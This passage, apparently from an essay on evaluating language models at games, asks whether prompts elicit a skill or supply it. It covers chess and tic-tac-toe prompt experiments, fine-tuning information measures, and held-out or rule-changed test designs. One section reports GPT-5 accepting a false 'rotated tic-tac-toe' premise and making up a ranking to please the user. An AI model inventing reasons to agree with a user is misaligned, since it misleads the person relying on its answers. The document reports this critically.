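In chess, a short prompt with no advice on moves had a large effect on an older model. In 2023 a user played 19 games on Chess.com using moves from GPT-3.5, the model behind the standard version of ChatGPT. In a 37-word prompt, the user cast the model as a grandmaster, asked it to win quickly, and explained that they would send the moves so far and wanted only the next one back. GPT-3.5 won 11 games, lost six and drew two, and reached a rating of 1402. Nearly all of its moves were legal, including in a game of 61 moves.

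The rating is rough because the user counted an illegal move as a resignation, started a new chat when the model once returned ten moves instead of one, and called one game a draw because the opponent had hardly been present. The user also tried two games with GPT-4, which made many illegal moves.

Another user compared GPT-3.5 with and without a special prompt and estimated that it played at about 1000 Elo with the prompt. In one game, the user chose a bizarre opening so that the model could not rely on games it had seen, but the model still played legally and gave checkmate on move 19. It also beat the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish in 22 moves. Against the next two levels, it tried illegal moves on moves 33 and 20. Without the prompt, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one game and by move 14 in another.

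That comparison rests on six games. In the games with the prompt, GPT-3.5 also received the complete record of the game on every turn, and the user suspected that the record was what helped. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4, because it played legally for a long time without the prompt.

None of these weaknesses affects the point about coverage. Neither the Chess.com prompt nor a record of the moves so far specifies which move to play next, so a prompt-only baseline would have moved at random. Whatever skill GPT-3.5 showed must have come from its training, and the prompt elicited it. The success of the tic-tac-toe prompt is much weaker evidence of skill, because that prompt could have supplied every answer.

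Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions, and for most of them nobody knows the best move. Connect Four, played on a grid of seven columns and six rows, is smaller than chess but much larger than tic-tac-toe. It has 4,531,985,219,092 positions, so even at one token each, a million-token prompt could list fewer than one in four million of them. A fixed policy would need only a small part of the full list, just as 96 entries are enough for tic-tac-toe, and clever rules could shorten it further. The size of a game is a good first guide to whether a prompt could contain the answers, but for a mid-sized game the tester still has to read the prompt and count the answers it contains.

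### Measuring help in bits

Coverage describes the prompt, so it doesn't measure how much of the help a particular model needed. Researchers have recently tried to measure this for fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task). Fine-tuning may elicit a skill the model already had or teach it a new one, and the before-and-after scores can look the same in both cases.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to count the bits of useful information that a model absorbs from the examples. They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she sends them to Bob one at a time. The more probable the model considers an answer, the fewer bits she needs to send it. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the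 same way, so the next answer may be cheaper. If the model gives the correct answer probability *p*, sending it costs −log₂ *p* bits. The excess description length, or EDL, is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \cdot L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cost of the *i*-th answer before the model has trained on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average cost of an answer to a new question once training is over. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that training has not reduced. What remains is what the model took from the examples and can use on new ones.

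Suppose we train two models on 200 tic-tac-toe positions, each with one correct move (the numbers here are invented). The first model's loss is 2 bits on each of the first five answers and 0.1 bits on each one after that. The second model's loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.1 over all 200. Both end at 0.1 bits on new positions. The first has an EDL of 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits, and the second about 200 × 0.95 = 190 bits. The first model could probably already play the game and only had to learn what output we wanted, while the second had to learn the game.

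Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to change differently in the two cases as the training set grows. In elicitation, it falls steadily because the first few examples have most of the effect. In teaching, it may rise at first, since a model may have to see many parts of a task before it can handle new cases. They compare this to collecting a full set of coupons. A learner that memorised Lomont's 96 entries one by one from examples drawn at random would need nearly 500 examples on average to see them all.

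One example can also help a model more than its length suggests. They point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and that a single example may be enough to show which is wanted. A model that can add will then get the other sums right too. They also recommend scoring only the answer itself, because a model still learning the answer format can look as if it is acquiring a skill. This is close to the distinction between format help and content help in a prompt.

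The experiments so far support the idea. Donoway and colleagues tested several families of small models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers, the EDL dropped to almost zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure more widely, also finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, in many cases a few bits from a single example.

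*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can change. A language model has billions of them. Training only 10 to 100, chosen at random, closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. So few parameters could hardly store a complex new skill, which means most of the skill was presumably already in the model.

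Help given while a model works on a problem is closer to a prompt. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improves its answer by asking a stronger one yes-or-no questions. With at most ten answers, or ten bits, it closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two on easier tests in science, mathematics and coding, and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Ten bits is very little next to a full solution to a coding problem, but it is more than enough for a move in tic-tac-toe, where even the opening move takes only 3.2 bits to name. The tester should therefore compare the amount of help with the size of the answer. An exhaustive prompt contains the whole answer for every position.

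EDL doesn't carry over directly to the GPT-4 case. Donoway and colleagues define it for fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, and a prompt doesn't. The value also depends on the training method, and it doesn't distinguish a model that improved by understanding the task from one that improved by memorising patterns. But the logic is still useful. If a model loses with a bare-rules prompt and plays perfectly after a few bits of content help, it very likely had most of the skill already. If it plays perfectly only when given all 441 bits, the prompt may have supplied everything. A tester who has tried only the full table can't tell whether the model needed all of it or only the first line.

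## Compare prompts that give more and less help

To find out how much of the table a model needed, the tester can test it on the same positions with a series of prompts, each adding one kind of help to the previous prompt.

### Seven prompts, from bare rules to the full table

The series begins with a bare-rules prompt. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) includes a typical one, which explains how the players take turns and what counts as a win. The prompt names squares by column and row, so C1R2 is the square in the first column and second row, and on each turn it lists both players' moves so far. A model that gets only this list has to reconstruct the board before it can identify a threat.

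The first addition is a clearer board, such as a drawn grid with numbered squares. This is format help, because anybody could draw the same grid from the list of moves.

The next prompt also lists the legal moves. In tic-tac-toe these are the empty squares, so the list is format help too, as long as its order doesn't hint at which moves are good. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes how a list of chess moves could give such a hint. If a tester takes the moves from the chess program Stockfish in a mode that ranks them, the best move will be first, and a model that tends to pick early items will look stronger than it is. Shuffling the list removes the hint.

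The tester then lets the model reason at length before it answers, either by telling it to think step by step or by raising its reasoning effort, a setting that many recent models have. Neither method shows which move is good, so this also counts as format help. But unlike a clearer board, it gives the model more computation, so the tester should keep the same setting in all later prompts.

The levels of content help, from least to most, are general strategy (such as Newell and Simon's eight rules), worked positions (sample boards with their best moves), and the full table. For a finer scale, a tester can insert a prompt with short rules and a list of the positions where they fail. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) counts the positions in small games where a few tactical rules already match the result of perfect play; the remaining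 positions need a table.

### Wordle and other cases of format help

The distinction between format and content matters because people often dismiss any success that needed a special prompt. Andrew Mayne, who worked on prompts for OpenAI's early models, defends one such success in *Bracketing Letters for Wordle*. In Wordle, the player guesses a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right, misplaced or absent. GPT-4 often lost track of the letters and made guesses that ignored the feedback. Mayne blamed the way models split text into tokens, which can turn "magic" and "MAGIC" into quite different tokens even though people see the same word.

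To address this, Mayne put each letter in its own brackets, as in [M][A][G][I][C], and gave the feedback letter by letter. GPT-4 could then follow the rules and make sensible guesses, although Mayne does not claim that it became a great player. Some people called the brackets cheating, but he describes them as a way to "fix the interface" and says they neither add knowledge nor give the model the answer.

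Mayne reports no scores, so it is unclear how much the brackets helped, but his argument is sound. Anyone can add or remove the brackets without knowing the secret word, so the brackets can't carry information about it. Similarly, any addition to a tic-tac-toe prompt is format help if somebody who knows nothing about strategy could have written it from the rules and the current board. If the 2023 prompt contained "the entire strategy", as the critic said, it would fail this test.

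Prompt format can have a large effect even after fine-tuning. The LessWrong post *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned to play chess. The model played much better when the prompt gave the game so far as a single block of moves than when it gave the same moves as alternating user and assistant messages.

The blogger Dynomight found something similar with GPT-4o. *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* summarises a first test, in which 13 models played against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Most were terrible, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the older model that ReaderM had cited, played well. Dynomight considered four explanations: training models to follow instructions might destroy their chess skill, this model might have seen more chess games, differences in architecture might matter, or different kinds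 of training data might compete with one another.

All four suggest that the weak models lacked the skill, but Dynomight's next experiments made that less likely for GPT-4o. Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that better prompts made GPT-4o play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most effective changes were including three example inputs with their expected outputs and having the model repeat the whole game before giving its next move.

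Repeating the game only helps with format, since the moves were already in the prompt. The examples are harder to classify because they contain chess moves. But three examples can't cover the thousands of positions that might follow, so they probably helped mainly by showing GPT-4o what kind of answer to give. Most of the skill must already have been in the model. In tic-tac-toe, three examples would be more likely to supply the answers themselves, because a test is much more likely to reach a position that an example covers.

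### How to read the curve

The tester can plot the score for each prompt and compare it with the prompt-only baseline, the score of a program that copies moves from the prompt and otherwise moves at random. In the invented numbers below, a random legal move is correct 40 per cent of the time, and the worked positions cover 20 per cent of the test positions. The baseline for the prompt with worked positions is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52 per cent.

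| Addition to the prompt | Kind of help | Prompt-only baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare rules) | – | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Clearer board | format | 40% | 62% | 43% |
| Legal moves | format | 40% | 64% | 44% |
| Room to reason | format | 40% | 90% | 45% |
| General strategy | content | 40% | 96% | 46% |
| Worked positions | content | 52% | 97% | 57% |
| Full table | content | 100% | 100% | 99% |

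Model A reaches 90 per cent before the prompt contains any strategy. It must already have been able to play, or to work out how from the rules, and it needed only a readable board and time to reason. We therefore learn almost nothing more about it from its perfect score with the full table.

Model B stays within a few points of the baseline, hardly better than chance, even when the prompt gives it the rules, a clear board, the strategy and room to reason. Its one large jump comes when the prompt includes the full table of moves. A program that just copies moves makes the same jump, so a jump only at this last step suggests that the model is looking up moves.

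This does not prove that the model is copying, since the strategy may have been badly worded, or the model may learn better from many examples than from general advice. Leaving out half the table and testing the model on the missing half can distinguish these possibilities from copying.

If the big jump comes when the prompt adds general strategy, the model deserves more credit than Model B, because it still has to find the lines and forks itself. We can't tell from the curve whether it lacked the idea of a fork before then, or had the idea but didn't apply it.

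Small differences in score between prompts are often noise. With 100 test positions, a score of 90 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 83 to 94 per cent, so a gain of two or three points is weak evidence that a prompt is better. It helps to use the same positions with every prompt and count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

The order of the additions also matters. A list of legal moves may help a model that can't read the board but make no difference once the prompt shows the board clearly. To find out what one addition does on its own, it is best to test it both with and without the others.

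### Three experiments with tic-tac-toe prompts

No published experiment seems to include the whole series, but several cover parts of it. Gieseler (2024), in *Consciousness, Reasoning and LLMs playing tic-tac-toe*, compared nine setups at the company CloudWalk, using GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. The test had 100 positions, chosen with the minimax algorithm, where the next move could change the result most.

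With no special instructions, GPT-4o struggled even to suggest valid moves. It improved substantially when told to think step by step. Gieseler then gave it Newell and Simon's rules in four setups that differed in how the model had to write its answer. One setup, which divided the reasoning into prescribed steps within a single answer, made the results worse. Making a separate call to the model for each step gave the best results with the version of GPT-4o available then. A newer version, which OpenAI had trained to handle fixed answer formats, did equally well in a single call.

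How GPT-4o had to answer therefore made a visible difference, even though the strategic advice was the same. Both o1 models did better without the rules than GPT-4o did with them. Adding the rules raised o1-preview's score by five points, to the best of the nine results. On 100 positions, that gain could be chance, but it is clear enough that room to reason helped these models more than the strategy did. None of the setups contained a table of moves to copy.

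The second experiment used far more content help. In *LMAct*, a Google DeepMind study, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) filled the prompts of several models with games played by an expert, up to 512 in some tasks. In tic-tac-toe, the expert was a minimax program and its opponent moved at random. Each game began from a partly filled board. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The expert could win only 85 per cent of these games and drew the rest, so its average score was 0.85. The prompt did not explain the rules, so the models had to recognise the game from the examples.

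The team first tested two kinds of format help with one expert game in the prompt, before varying the number of games. The table gives the average scores over 100 test games with the board drawn in text.

| Model | Neither | Step-by-step reasoning | Legal moves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| o1-mini | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
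| o1-preview | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| o1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

A list of legal moves was enough to bring o1 close to the expert. Asking o1 to reason step by step made no difference when it had no list and seems to have lowered its score when it did, probably because o1 already reasons before it answers. GPT-4o needed both the list and the instruction to reason step by step to reach even 0.20. The list may have helped partly by reducing illegal moves, which Ruoss and colleagues replaced with random legal ones. When the board was shown as an image, o1's best score fell to 0.60.

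Both o1-mini and o1-preview improved as the prompt included more expert games, and they reached the expert's level with 256. Most of the other models played little better than randomly, however many games the prompt included.

In a control experiment, the team showed each model one game and asked it to reproduce the expert's moves. The models generally did this well when the board was given as text. So models like GPT-4o could copy a move from one game in the prompt but didn't play well when given hundreds of good games. This gives some support to the view that GPT-4's use of thousands of words of strategy was itself an achievement.

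The success of o1-mini and o1-preview is harder to interpret. Ruoss and colleagues made sure that no test game began from the same position as a game in the prompt. But tic-tac-toe is so small that a test game could still reach a position from one of those games after a move or two, and this will happen more often as the prompt contains more games. A program that copies moves from the prompt would also have improved with more games, so the models' scores are best compared with that program's score at 256 games.

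The third experiment is closer to the worked-positions prompt. Banfi and Gamage (2026), in *LLMs for Game Theory*, stored a random sample of about 20 per cent of all possible boards, along with their best moves. On each turn, their system searched this store for boards similar to the current one and added them to the prompt of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. They tested several ways of reasoning with and without these examples, so we can see the separate effects of the examples and the reasoning. Each setup played 100 games, and its score is wins minus losses as a percentage of those games.

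Without stored boards or step-by-step reasoning, the model scored −11.6. Adding only stored boards, with more of them when the model was unsure, raised the score to −2.8. Adding only reasoning that explored a tree of possible continuations raised it to −2.7. With both, the model scored +9.8. Each kind of help alone therefore raised the score by about 9 points, and the two together raised it by about 21. The tree took an average of 188 calls to the model per game. A method that explored several lines only when the model was unsure scored +9.5 with 48 calls.

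The sampling error over 100 games is several points, so only the larger differences between these scores are meaningful. The opponent was also deliberately imperfect, and the published formula for its moves gives the highest probability to moves near the bottom of the ranking. Unless the formula has the ranking backwards, the opponent was very weak, and a score of +9.8 against it is not impressive.

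The search for similar boards may also give the model the best move. Banfi and Gamage trained the search to place boards with the same best move close together. If the training worked, the retrieved boards in the prompt will often have the best move for the current position written beside them, even when that position is not in the store. A program that plays the most common move among the retrieved boards might do well, so the right baseline is that program rather than one that looks only for exact matches.

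### When more instructions make a model worse

The curve can rise, stay level or even fall as the prompt gets longer. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The first was just the question. The second added an instruction to think step by step. The third, which Khan calls Sculpting, told the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, and show every calculation.

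On 100 problems, GPT-4o solved 88 with the question alone, 93 with step-by-step reasoning and 97 with the strict rules. In one problem, a host invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags for each because a quarter of them won't come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and counted nine bags instead of 12. The strict rules made it follow the wording of the problem, and it answered correctly.

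GPT-5 did worse with the same rules. On 1,317 problems, it scored 94.00 per cent with the rules and 96.36 per cent when simply told to think step by step, a difference of about 31 problems. Khan found that the rules made GPT-5 read the problems too literally, and named the reversal the Prompting Inversion. GPT-4o's advantage with the rules was four problems out of 100, which could be luck. GPT-5's loss is small but was measured on a much larger sample.

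These were arithmetic problems, so we can't assume the same pattern in games, and in Gieseler's test the strongest model gained from extra rules. But the same thing could happen in tic-tac-toe. Newell and Simon's rules miss a forced win in at least one position, and a model that could find this win on its own might give it up to follow them. Someone who has a long prompt that worked for an old model should therefore still try the bare rules on a new one, because the long prompt itself may cause a poor score.

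### How current models play from the rules

The defeats of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and o1 described earlier date from 2023 to early 2025, and results are very different now. The best recent evidence is *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, August 2026). Nine models each played 100 games of ordinary tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, moving first in half of them. The prompt described the position and the legal moves in words but gave no strategy. Rada and Lisý set reasoning effort to high for every model that had such a setting.

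| Model | Draws | Losses | Invalid answers | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 1 | 0 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 91 | 9 | 0 | 95.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 90 | 10 | 0 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 84 | 16 | 0 | 92.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80 | 12 | 8 | 90.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 76 | 22 | 2 | 88.0% |

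The last column leaves out positions in which every legal move is equally good. Judging by Rada and Lisý's confidence intervals, a game contains only about two positions where the choice matters. GLM-5.2 chose correctly in 95.7 per cent of them, so it would be expected to finish about 91 per cent of its games without a mistake, which matches its actual result.

A language model no longer needs an exhaustive prompt to play tic-tac-toe well. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes, and even the weakest model in the table drew three-quarters of its games. Some strong models still lose occasionally. GPT-5.4, for example, lost four of 100 games to the perfect opponent and one of another 100 to an opponent that moved at random.

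Reasoning effort made a large difference to the smaller models. GPT-5 mini chose an optimal move 75.8 per cent of the time with low effort, 88.7 per cent with medium and 92.2 per cent with high. It wrote about five times as much text per move with high effort as with low. A tester who leaves this setting low could easily conclude that the model needs a strategy in the prompt when more reasoning effort would be enough.

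Rada and Lisý also gave GPT-5 nano content help drawn from its own games. Their system stored past positions with comments on each move and, after every 20 games, condensed them into about twenty general rules, none of which could refer to a particular board. They ran the model at medium effort to leave room for improvement. It drew 82.6 per cent of its games against the perfect opponent with the stored positions and comments, and 86.8 per cent when it also had the rules.

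An earlier version of the system never drew a game, mostly because it produced invalid moves or answers that the software couldn't read. Fixing the way its parts exchanged answers and removing duplicate positions from its memory raised the draw rate to 81.8 per cent, even without comments or rules. If Rada and Lisý had tested only the first version, they might have concluded that GPT-5 nano couldn't play at all.

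Better prompts don't make every small model play well. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used a program to improve the prompts for Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than the leading models, and found that this alone did not produce strong play. Further training on positions with their best moves did make the model more accurate.

There seems to be no published tic-tac-toe test of the newest models, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. They can probably play at least nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already played perfectly, but this is an inference from older models. A tester who wants to make a claim about one of these models should run a hundred games, which costs little.

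### Benchmarks that list the legal moves

Rada and Lisý included the legal moves in the prompt, so these recent results do not come from a strict bare-rules prompt. Many benchmarks include them by default. Sha and colleagues put them in every prompt, together with the rules and the current board. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and reports that even the leading models fall short of the top score on its set of board games.

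A list of legal moves makes a test easier to run and focuses it on the choice between moves, but the result no longer shows that the model can work out what the rules allow. This matters a lot in chess, where a player has to check whether a move exposes the king, and much less in tic-tac-toe, where the list only names the empty squares. Even so, the rise in o1's score from 0.58 to 0.83 suggests that a list can help a model that has trouble with the board.

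Comparisons with 2023 results need particular care, because a new model with the list and an old one without it are taking different tests. But the list is unlikely to explain most of the progress. In one LMAct setup, GPT-4o had the list and room to reason, and still scored only 0.20 against an opponent that moved at random.

The effect of the list also depends on what happens after an illegal move. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), models played complete games on a small board, and an illegal or unreadable move lost the game. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 121 of its 160 games this way before training on the task. It finished too few games to measure the quality of its moves. After training, it lost none of its 154 games this way, and 77 per cent of its moves in completed games were optimal.

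Under a rule like this, a list of legal moves could raise a model's score sharply without making the model any better at choosing among them. In LMAct, where a random legal move replaced each illegal one, the same model would have kept playing, and the random moves would sometimes have helped it. The tester should therefore count illegal moves separately from bad ones and, if possible, run the test both with and without the list. If the two scores are the same, the list made no difference to that model, and the tester can report the result as bare-rules play.

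## Test positions and rules that the prompt does not cover

A model that plays well only with the full table, as Model B did, may be copying its moves from the prompt. To find out, the tester has to ask for moves that the prompt doesn't contain. The easiest way is to delete some entries from the table and test the model on those positions. Harder tests rename the squares, put a wrong move in the table, reverse the goal, enlarge the board or replace the game with a new one. Minimax can still compute the correct moves as long as the changed game is small.

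### Delete entries and their reflections

The tester picks some positions, deletes their entries and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model does well on the remaining entries but no better than chance on the deleted ones, it was looking up its moves. If it does well on both, it can find moves that the prompt doesn't give. Also testing the deleted positions with the bare-rules prompt shows whether the model learned this from the table, as ReaderM's comparison with teaching requires, or could already do it.

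Deleting an entry properly takes some care. Number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row, and suppose X opens in the centre, O takes 9, X takes 1 and O takes 6. It is X's turn:

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | X | O
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | O
```

X has to take 3, because O wins there on the next move if X plays any of the other four squares. Taking 3 also wins the game for X, because it creates threats at both 2 and 7 and O can block only one. A random move is therefore right one time in five.

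A position is held out only if the prompt does not contain its answer in any orientation. Deleting the entry "X on 1 and 5, O on 6 and 9: take 3" is therefore not enough, because the table probably also contains "X on 1 and 5, O on 8 and 9: take 7". This is the same position flipped over the diagonal from 1 to 9, which swaps 6 with 8 and 3 with 7. A model can get the answer 3 by flipping the 7 back, without detecting the threat. The tester has to delete the entries for all eight orientations of the position.

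Later entries can leak the answer as well. If the table also lists X's reply to O's next move, that entry already shows X's mark on 3. The tester should delete every entry for a later position reached from the tested one, and search for the tested position by its board rather than by the order of moves, since O may have taken 6 before 9.

Leaks of this kind are almost certain if the tester picks positions at random. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* reports a random split that put 80 per cent of all 5,478 positions in the training set. All 549 test positions had a rotated or mirrored twin there. For a position with eight orientations, the chance that all seven twins stay out of training is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

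The small model in that study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, seems to have made little use of the twins. When the researchers kept all orientations of a position on the same side of the split, it chose a best move in 71.9 per cent of the held-out positions and 72.9 per cent of the training positions. Its moves on pairs of boards that were rotations or reflections of each other matched only about 57 per cent of the time. A stronger model might well exploit the symmetry, so the twins should still be removed. Showing a model the same position in all eight orientations is also an easy way to test how much it relies on how the board is written.

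It is better to set up the held-out positions directly than to wait for them to come up in games, because a perfect opponent never makes the mistake that led to the board above. Rada and Lisý found that GPT-OSS 120B drew 80 of 100 games against a perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker one, mostly because it gave more invalid answers. They suspect that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that are rare in training data. Sha and colleagues chose test positions with equal numbers of wins, blocks, forks, defences against forks and quieter positions, and left out those where every move is equally good. This design also suits a held-out test, since a model may be able to block but not fork.

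### Rename the squares and marks

The tester can also replace X and O with other symbols, or rename the squares, and leave the table in the old notation. A program that matches text will then fail, but a model that can translate between the notations can still copy every move because the game hasn't changed. Renaming therefore tests whether a model depends on familiar wording, and it is most useful together with deleted entries or a bare-rules prompt.

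Rada and Lisý tried four disguises of tic-tac-toe and gave no strategy in the prompt. The mildest left out the name of the game and used B and W as marks. In another, players took turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that added up to 15 won. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can fill a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version added 5 to every number, which raised the winning total to 30. The last was a story about crossing a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps. The table gives the share of optimal moves against a perfect opponent for six of the nine models.

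| Model | Ordinary | B and W | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |

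The disguises had little effect on the strongest models' performance. But a model that recognises the disguised game can still use what it remembers about tic-tac-toe, so Rada and Lisý also counted how often the summaries of the models' reasoning named the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's summaries named it in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the disguise, so its perfect scores may be partly due to memory. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's summaries named it in only 26 per cent of cases in the version with a total of 30, and the model still chose well 99.1 per cent of the time. This is better evidence that a model worked from the rules, although it could have recognised the game without naming it.

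A model may score lower after renaming because it has to translate the new terms. GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens per move in the ordinary game and about 3,600 in the river story. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the researchers drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. Replacing X and O with random symbols lowered its score less.

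### Rotated tic-tac-toe

A much-discussed question about a supposedly changed game doesn't test play. In Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…*, the economist Gary Smith describes telling GPT-5 that he had invented "rotated tic-tac-toe", in which the board turns 90 degrees to the right before the game starts. An empty grid looks the same after this turn, so the game is the same.

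GPT-5 answered that the game was mathematically the same, but that people might find it harder because the rotation would upset their visual habits. Smith then asked it to rank three rotations by how much they would confuse human players. It put 90 degrees right first, 90 degrees left second and 180 degrees last, and explained the ranking by referring to rows, columns and reading direction. The explanation is nonsense, since a player who sits down at an empty board can't tell how it was rotated.

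Smith takes this as a sign that language models aren't intelligent. The exchange is fair evidence that GPT-5 would go along with a silly premise and make up reasons for it, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5 plays, because nobody made a move. Smith also encouraged the mistake by presenting the game as new and then asking which rotation was the most confusing.

Other models handled the premise better, according to people who discussed the exchange online. They reported that Claude Opus 4.1 called the game identical to the ordinary one and that Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a joke. One commenter got GPT-5 to call the rotation purely cosmetic when it had more time to reason, and suspected that Smith had used a weaker version. Each of these results comes from a single chat, as does Smith's.

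The tester could apply this idea to play by rotating a board mid-game and asking for the next move. The right answer is the move for the original board, rotated the same way. This is the comparison of orientations described above.

### Plant a wrong move

Harding and Sharadin checked for copying by changing the answer in the prompt and seeing whether the model's answer changed too. To do this with the board above, the tester restores the deleted entry but writes "take 2" instead of "take 3". The wrong move looks good because it threatens to win at both 3 and 8, but O wins first by taking 3. The tester should again leave out the rotated and reflected entries, because the model could otherwise correct the mistake by comparing entries.

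A model that takes 2 is probably copying the table, especially if it rarely chose 2 when the entry was missing. A model that takes 3 has gone against the prompt. But a model that can recognize the mistake may still take 2 because it was instructed to follow the table, so it helps to run the test twice, once with instructions to follow the table exactly and once with a warning that the table may contain mistakes and a request for the best move. Copying the losing move in the second case is much stronger evidence that the model can't tell good moves from bad ones.

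Another useful test is to replace a good move in the table with an equally good one. If the model switches to the new move, it is using the table. If it ignores both this harmless change and harmful ones, it is probably relying on what it learned in training, and the table may have contributed little to its success.

A model that overrules the prompt may be repeating what it remembers from training rather than reasoning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a test using questions whose premises contradicted familiar facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for one with 3 billion. The models tended to give the familiar answer instead of using the new premise. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the remembered move and the reasoned move are usually the same, so a tester can tell them apart only by changing the rules.

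### Reverse the goal

The simplest rule change is to make three in a row lose. This keeps the board and the legal moves but makes much of the old strategy harmful. A player who follows a table for the ordinary game will complete a line when possible, which now loses immediately.

In the position above, the best move changes from 3 to 4, the only one of the five empty squares that avoids a forced loss. If X takes 3, X can no longer take 2 or 7 without completing a line. O replies on 4, which leaves 8 as X's only safe square. After X takes 8, O takes either 2 or 7, and X has to take the other and loses.

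The same board can therefore be used in three tests, and the model's mistakes give some idea of what it is doing:

| X's move | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 3 | Correct in the ordinary game. In the reversed game, the model is still following the old strategy. |
| 7 | With the entry deleted but its reflection left in, the model copied the reflected entry and forgot to flip the move back. |
| 2 | With the planted error, the model copied it. |
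| 4 | Correct in the reversed game. |

One answer could easily be luck, so a test needs dozens of positions. The tester should also run the reversed game both with the old table in the prompt and without it. A model that plays well only when the table is removed can work out the new game but is too easily misled by text that no longer applies.

In the best-known experiments with changed rules, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a condition that people normally take for granted. The changes were meant to leave the method for solving each task the same, so a model with a general method would do about as well as before. The chess task tested a model's grasp of the rules, not the quality of its moves. The researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal.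 GPT-4 was right 87.8 per cent of the time with the normal setup and 53.6 per cent with the swap, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

Wu and colleagues' closest case to a reversed goal uses the card game SET. Three cards form a set if, for each of four features, they are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues inverted the rule for one feature, the number of symbols, so that exactly two of the three cards had to match. GPT-4 had to find the card that completed a set. When told to think step by step, it found the right card every time under the normal rule and 61 per cent of the time under the inverted one. Without that instruction, its accuracy fell from 100 per cent under the normal rule to 21 per cent under the inverted one.

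These results count against the idea that GPT-4 in 2023 could apply a newly stated rule as well as a familiar one. But another of the experiments gives ReaderM some support. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2 per cent of the time in base 10 and only 38.6 per cent in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base 9 score rose to 88.4 per cent, still below its score in base 10. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand test sums, so GPT-4 must have learned something more general from them.

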